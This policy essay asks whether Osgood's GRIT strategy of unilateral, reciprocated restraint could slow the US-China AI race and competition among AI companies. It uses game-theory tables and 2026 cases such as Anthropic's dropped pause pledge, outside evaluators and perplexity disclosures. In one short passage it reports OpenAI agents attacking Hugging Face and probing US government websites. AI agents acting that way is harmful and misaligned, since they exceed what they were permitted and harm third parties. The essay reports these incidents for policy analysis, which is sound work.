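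Profit is a third motive, and reassurance does not reduce it. An American company would still want to release its next model before its American competitors even if everyone in Washington stopped worrying about China. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Osgood made a similar complaint about scare campaigns over Soviet strength.

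Both countries fear that people might lose control of AI, and this shared fear could help an initiator. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, building alone is worth 5 and joint restraint 3. Suppose that if either country builds, there is a probability r of a disaster worth −10 to each. Building alone is then worth 5(1 − r) − 10r, or 5 − 15r. This is less than the 3 from joint restraint once r is above about 13%, and the game becomes an assurance game.

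How confident each country must be in the other's restraint depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks AI is. If both put the risk at 15%, restraint is the better choice only if a country is at least 77% sure the other will hold back. If both put it at 30%, 22% is enough, because building AI is then much less attractive. If governments believe evidence about the danger, it could therefore encourage cooperation more than evidence about good intentions. But Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

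### Possible first steps

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. They assume that the initiator acts alone and asks for nothing specific.

| Step | Cost to the initiator | Visibility to the rival | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish safety methods** | Low, unless they also make models more capable | High | None once published |
| **Report its own AI incidents** | Low to moderate: embarrassment and exposed weaknesses | Moderate, because unreported incidents stay hidden | Easy to stop, but past reports remain |
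| **Invite the rival's experts to safety forums** | Low | High | Easy |
| **Require safeguards at home** | Moderate, mostly for companies | High for the rules, low for their enforcement | Moderate, because a new government can repeal them |
| **Freeze chip controls (United States only)** | Moderate to high | High | Easy for the policy, hard for chips already sold |
| **Pause large training runs** | High, and higher as progress speeds up | Low without inspections | Easy |

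Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent for publishing safety methods. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Similarly, no country today would gain if its rival lost control of a superintelligent system.

This common interest makes sharing safe but a weak signal of cooperative intentions. Rendall and colleagues think sharing would show such intentions, but even a thoroughly hostile government might share the same methods, because it too would want its rival's AI to stay under control. Sharing a method that exposes a real danger could still help by raising the rival's estimate of the risk. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should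 probably want even its adversaries to use it.

Incident reports could serve a similar purpose, and the two governments could send them through the channel agreed in September. Either government could begin by reporting an accident of its own that did not affect the other country, announce the report publicly, and promise to continue. This would follow Osgood's rules closely. It would also address Xiao's worry about accidents that look like attacks, since a government with a record of admitting failures would be more believable when it said the latest one was unintended.

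Inviting Chinese experts to international safety meetings would be another small step. The international network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in November 2024 did not initially include China. Chinese access to the strongest American models is much more contentious. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and it shared the model with organisations, none of them Chinese, that could use it to strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but would keep the subject off the agenda because it is too politically sensitive in Washington.

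Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" relies mainly on domestic safeguards. Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange information about testing and regulation. China already requires developers to register and test models. It designed its early rules to protect its control over online information, but officials have since extended the same tools to companion chatbots and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

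Sheehan's proposal has more in common with the self-imposed limits that Horowitz described than with GRIT. Neither government would expand its safeguards as the other responded, or invite the other to match them. This protects both countries from exploitation, because a country that wanted its safeguards anyway loses nothing if its rival has none. But two countries could adopt good safeguards and still develop AI as fast as they can. Sheehan hopes that knowing about each other's precautions will calm the race somewhat, since each side would otherwise assume the worst. A government could turn parallel safeguards into GRIT by announcing that it would go further if the other country also took steps.

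### Would China exploit American restraint?

American critics of restraint often argue that if the United States slows down, China will not, and will win. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, calls this "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. But there are good reasons to worry. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile base, and if progress is fast, a few months of cheating could decide the contest. Chinese companies might also keep going for commercial reasons even if their government meant to reciprocate.

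Patell and Guest describe a deeper difficulty, which they call the power shift problem. A state's current behavior may be weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. An aggressive state could gain so much from that advantage that it would accept almost any sacrifice to look restrained until it was strong enough to strike.

The two-round signalling model described earlier shows how this can prevent reassurance. At 30% trust, and with a gain of 2 from exploiting the other side later, the stakes of the first round had to lie between 0.6 and 1.5. The lower limit rises with the gain from later exploitation, while the upper limit does not. Once that gain exceeds 5, the lower limit is above 1.5, and no first step has stakes low enough to be safe for a cooperative state and high enough to expose an exploiter.

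Uncertainty makes the problem less severe. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that any particular country will get one. If an exploiter values the prize at 20 but thinks it has only a 20% chance of winning, the prize's expected value is 4, and suitable first steps exist again, with stakes between 1.2 and 1.5. A government would have to be lucky to find a step in that narrow range.

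Others reply that racing has large dangers of its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring a rival would benefit the United States, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before American AI became too powerful. They are answering critics who see reassurance as an undeserved concession to an adversary.

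Some strategists would rather slow the race with threats. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would be ready to sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that this would slow both sides, but they can easily imagine it escalating. This policy would also leave little room for GRIT, because each government would have to keep threatening the other.

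The fear of exploitation is a strong argument against a long American pause in training that nobody can verify. It has little force against publishing safety methods or reporting incidents, because China would gain little advantage by ignoring these steps. A president could take them now and see how China responded before considering anything riskier. But China could match them at just as little risk, so even several cooperative responses would reveal little about what it would do when more was at stake.

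Osgood's method also depends on repetition, and there may not be much time for it. A government that took one step every two months would take only six in a year. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AI to match the best human experts at most mental work within a decade, and that a few believe it already does. If progress then accelerates sharply, a government that has only just begun to build trust would have very little of it when making the most dangerous decisions.

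## Unilateral steps by AI companies

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published model training figures of a kind that AI companies usually keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published similar figures for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

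This is the clearest example of one AI company answering another's unilateral step, although the two companies gave up only information. Companies have also held back their own models, but rivals that did the same in response are much harder to find.

### How companies differ from states

An AI company has several rivals, whereas a superpower in 1962 had one main rival. The company's customers can switch to a competitor soon after a better model comes out, but a superpower's citizens could not switch sides if they disliked a concession. The company's investors have also paid for data centres and training runs, and want revenue. A company's closest equivalent to Osgood's secure deterrent is enough money and a good enough product to survive a slow year.

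Investors may not always press for speed, however. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had put off its next model. A single rise can have many causes, but this one suggests that a company can sometimes delay without frightening its shareholders.

Governments can force a company's rivals to match its unilateral steps, whereas neither superpower could appeal to a higher authority. But governments also enforce antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to, so a company that cannot safely negotiate a joint slowdown has an extra reason to act alone.

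### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic's first reported promise of restraint was informal. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on one of the company's models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". This case illustrates why Osgood's sixth rule requires a public announcement. Rivals could hardly respond to a promise that Anthropic had not published, and outsiders could not be certain whether the company had kept it.

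In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

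Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from developers of the most advanced models.

This looks more like imitation than reciprocation. A company reciprocates when it gives something up because its rival has done so, whereas a company that imitates copies a practice because it expects to benefit, and may keep it whatever its rival does next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he deliberately encourages imitation. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages,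 those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Its advantage over GRIT is that it works even if the companies distrust each other completely. But it can spread only practices that recruits, customers or journalists reward, and they are much more likely to reward a company for a written framework than for going a year without a new model.

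### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained the commitment to pause. The company gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might not be able to achieve the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cited, for instance, a RAND report that called the level of security needed to prevent theft by the best-equipped intelligence services "currently not possible".

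Anthropic also cited competition. It wrote that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

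The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks the question most important for GRIT: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A company that abandons a promise before it becomes expensive to keep makes its later promises less believable, and perhaps its rivals' promises too.

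Osgood would probably have advised Anthropic against making the promise. Under GRIT, the initiator takes larger steps only as the other side responds, and it does not give up what it needs for its own security. Anthropic's obligations grew as its models became more capable, whether or not any rival had made the same promise, and could have required it to stop while the others continued. The 2023 policy was therefore closer to the self-imposed limits that Horowitz described than to GRIT. The company's argument against pausing alone is strong, but it applied equally well in 2023.

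### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three stages and committed Anthropic to the first immediately and without conditions. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The second stage is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with governments such as China's. Both need other parties to agree.

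According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic on 12 September by pledging to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish its findings.

OpenAI took its own step on 16 November by signing agreements with four assessors. Under one, six people from the testing organisation Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of what Altman had pledged.

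Anthropic announced a step, Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI, Anthropic carried out its step, and OpenAI then took a smaller one. This sequence is fairly close to what Osgood had in mind. But between the pledges and the agreements, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, so it may have been responding to the government more than to Anthropic.

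The evaluators could still matter a great deal for later steps. A pause in training is hard for outsiders to see, but people working inside the company could confirm it. Whether they would notice a breach depends on what they are allowed to look at. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

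### Steps that held models back

OpenAI has twice stopped training its most advanced models. The first halt followed a cyberattack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also shifted resources to safety. The second halt came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

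OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible. But each halt followed an accident with OpenAI's own systems, and a company might stop to repair a dangerous product even if it had no interest in slowing its rivals.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of the first and largest stage of training for its next model from that month to January so that it could strengthen its security first, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that the company was moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

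Amodei presented this delay as a first step towards rules that he wanted Congress to pass, not as an answer to OpenAI's pause in September. Someone looking for reciprocation could still pair the two, much as Etzioni paired the friendly gestures of 1963, and Amodei did write that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

To limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

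Moonshot later released the model for anyone to download, so rivals can repeat the test to check the 81%, but they would need a version trained on the removed material to check the 90.5%. Users might be able to restore some of the lost skill by training the model further. Still, a company that competes on test scores accepted a lower one, and no rival is known to have removed similar material in response.

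### The exchange over perplexity

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published concern perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Pachocki wanted companies to commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first limit until people could better understand and monitor what models do. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They proposed that the limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each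 one.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They described what all companies should do. OpenAI could have turned this into a unilateral initiative by choosing a limit for itself and promising to stay below it for a fixed period.

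Publishing the data was a real but modest step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting the disadvantages of publishing and called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hoped that others would. Osgood wanted an initiator to use public opinion in this way. Anthropic published its own data four days after Mowshowitz's article.

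Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's own data support the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

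Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which he thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The second model's loss per token is 20% lower, so it would seem much closer to a limit. Measuring loss per character would remove most of this difference.

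Accurate figures could calm companies that overestimate a rival's lead, as Schelling argued about missiles. But they can also show that a rival is further ahead than anyone thought. Mowshowitz took OpenAI's data as further evidence that progress was accelerating, and a competitor who draws the same conclusion may speed up.

### The company cases against Osgood's rules

The table compares five of these steps with the rules that outsiders can most easily check. The ratings of sacrifice are rough.

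| Step | Sacrifice | Invitation to rivals (rule 7) | Carried out (rule 8) | Easy to check (rule 10) | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's safety policy, 2023** | Small at first, potentially very large | Implied | Partly: dropped the pause commitment in 2026 | The text, but not compliance | Similar frameworks |
| **Anthropic's evaluators, 2026** | Moderate: less secrecy | Indirect: asked governments to require it | Yes, about a month later | Yes, if access is broad | A matching pledge, then a narrower pilot |
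| **Moonshot's data removal, 2026** | Small to moderate | None reported | Yes | Partly | None known |
| **OpenAI's perplexity data, 2026** | Small to moderate | Yes | Yes, at once | Partly | Similar data from Anthropic |
| **Anthropic's training delay, 2026** | Moderate to large | Indirect: asked Congress for rules | Under way | Hard without evaluators | None known by early December |

Rivals responded to the disclosures but are not known to have responded to the two steps in the table that held a model back. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's delay became public only at the end of November. Still, this difference is what one would expect if companies match a rival's step mainly when they give up little by doing so.

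No company had promised to follow any of these steps with larger ones if others responded. The companies have followed Osgood's advice to announce steps much more closely than his advice to make them progressively larger.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

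On 18 September, people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs may well lose, because courts generally want more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour, but the case shows that companies face legal risk even when they act separately.

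GRIT fits awkwardly with antitrust law, because under its rules a company announces a step, invites its rivals to respond and takes further steps if they do. A lawyer could describe this as an offer followed by an acceptance. Even an invitation that nobody accepts can lead to legal action. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a conference call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war.

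Osgood's advice to leave the response open reduces the antitrust risk a little, since rivals that choose their own safety measures have not agreed on how much to produce. Companies can also choose steps that do not limit output, such as admitting evaluators or reporting accidents. A training delay is riskier, because customers could argue that they lost a better product. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough for modest steps.

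### What a company could do under Osgood's rules

Suppose a company normally begins a large training run every six months. It announces that it will start the next one two weeks late, whatever its rivals do, and will spend the time on safety tests. It invites other leading developers to take a safety step of their choice. If several do, the next delay will be four weeks. If none do, it will be two weeks again, and the company promises to continue for two years.

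The company also needs to limit its delays, perhaps to eight weeks a year, so that it keeps its customers and can pay for the next model. It should vary its steps by publishing safety methods or accident reports between training runs. Outside evaluators would have to see both the original schedule and the new one, because a company could otherwise invent a delay by claiming it had meant to start earlier. The company should also ask antitrust regulators for their opinion before announcing anything.

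With one rival, this plan might work for the same reasons it might work between states. With several rivals, each learns something about the initiator from the first delay but nothing about the other rivals. Google might believe that Anthropic wants to slow down and still keep going because it is worried about OpenAI.

The assurance game shows how quickly this problem grows. In the earlier version, a player needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose now that the companies decide independently, and that one company that keeps racing can undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

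| Number of rivals | Chance that all hold back if each is 80% likely to | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 92% |

These assumptions are somewhat too pessimistic. A company that is a year behind cannot catch up during a two-week delay, so the initiator can ignore it for a while. Companies also watch each other, and a second company that slows down may persuade a third to do the same.

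But the initiator also loses its means of retaliating against a single rival. A government with one rival can go back to small steps when that rival stops responding. If a company ends its delays because one competitor kept racing, it also punishes those that slowed down. It could partly avoid this by sharing some benefits, such as new safety tools or warnings about security flaws, only with companies that responded, but it would then have to withhold safety tools from the companies that most needed them.

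A law would deal with the holdouts more directly, which is probably why Amodei asked Congress for speed limits while delaying Anthropic's own model. Osgood thought a voluntary response reduced tension more than a forced one, but a company with five competitors may care more about whether they all slow down than about why. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Even if Congress disagreed with him, an American law would not stop Moonshot from training its next model in China.
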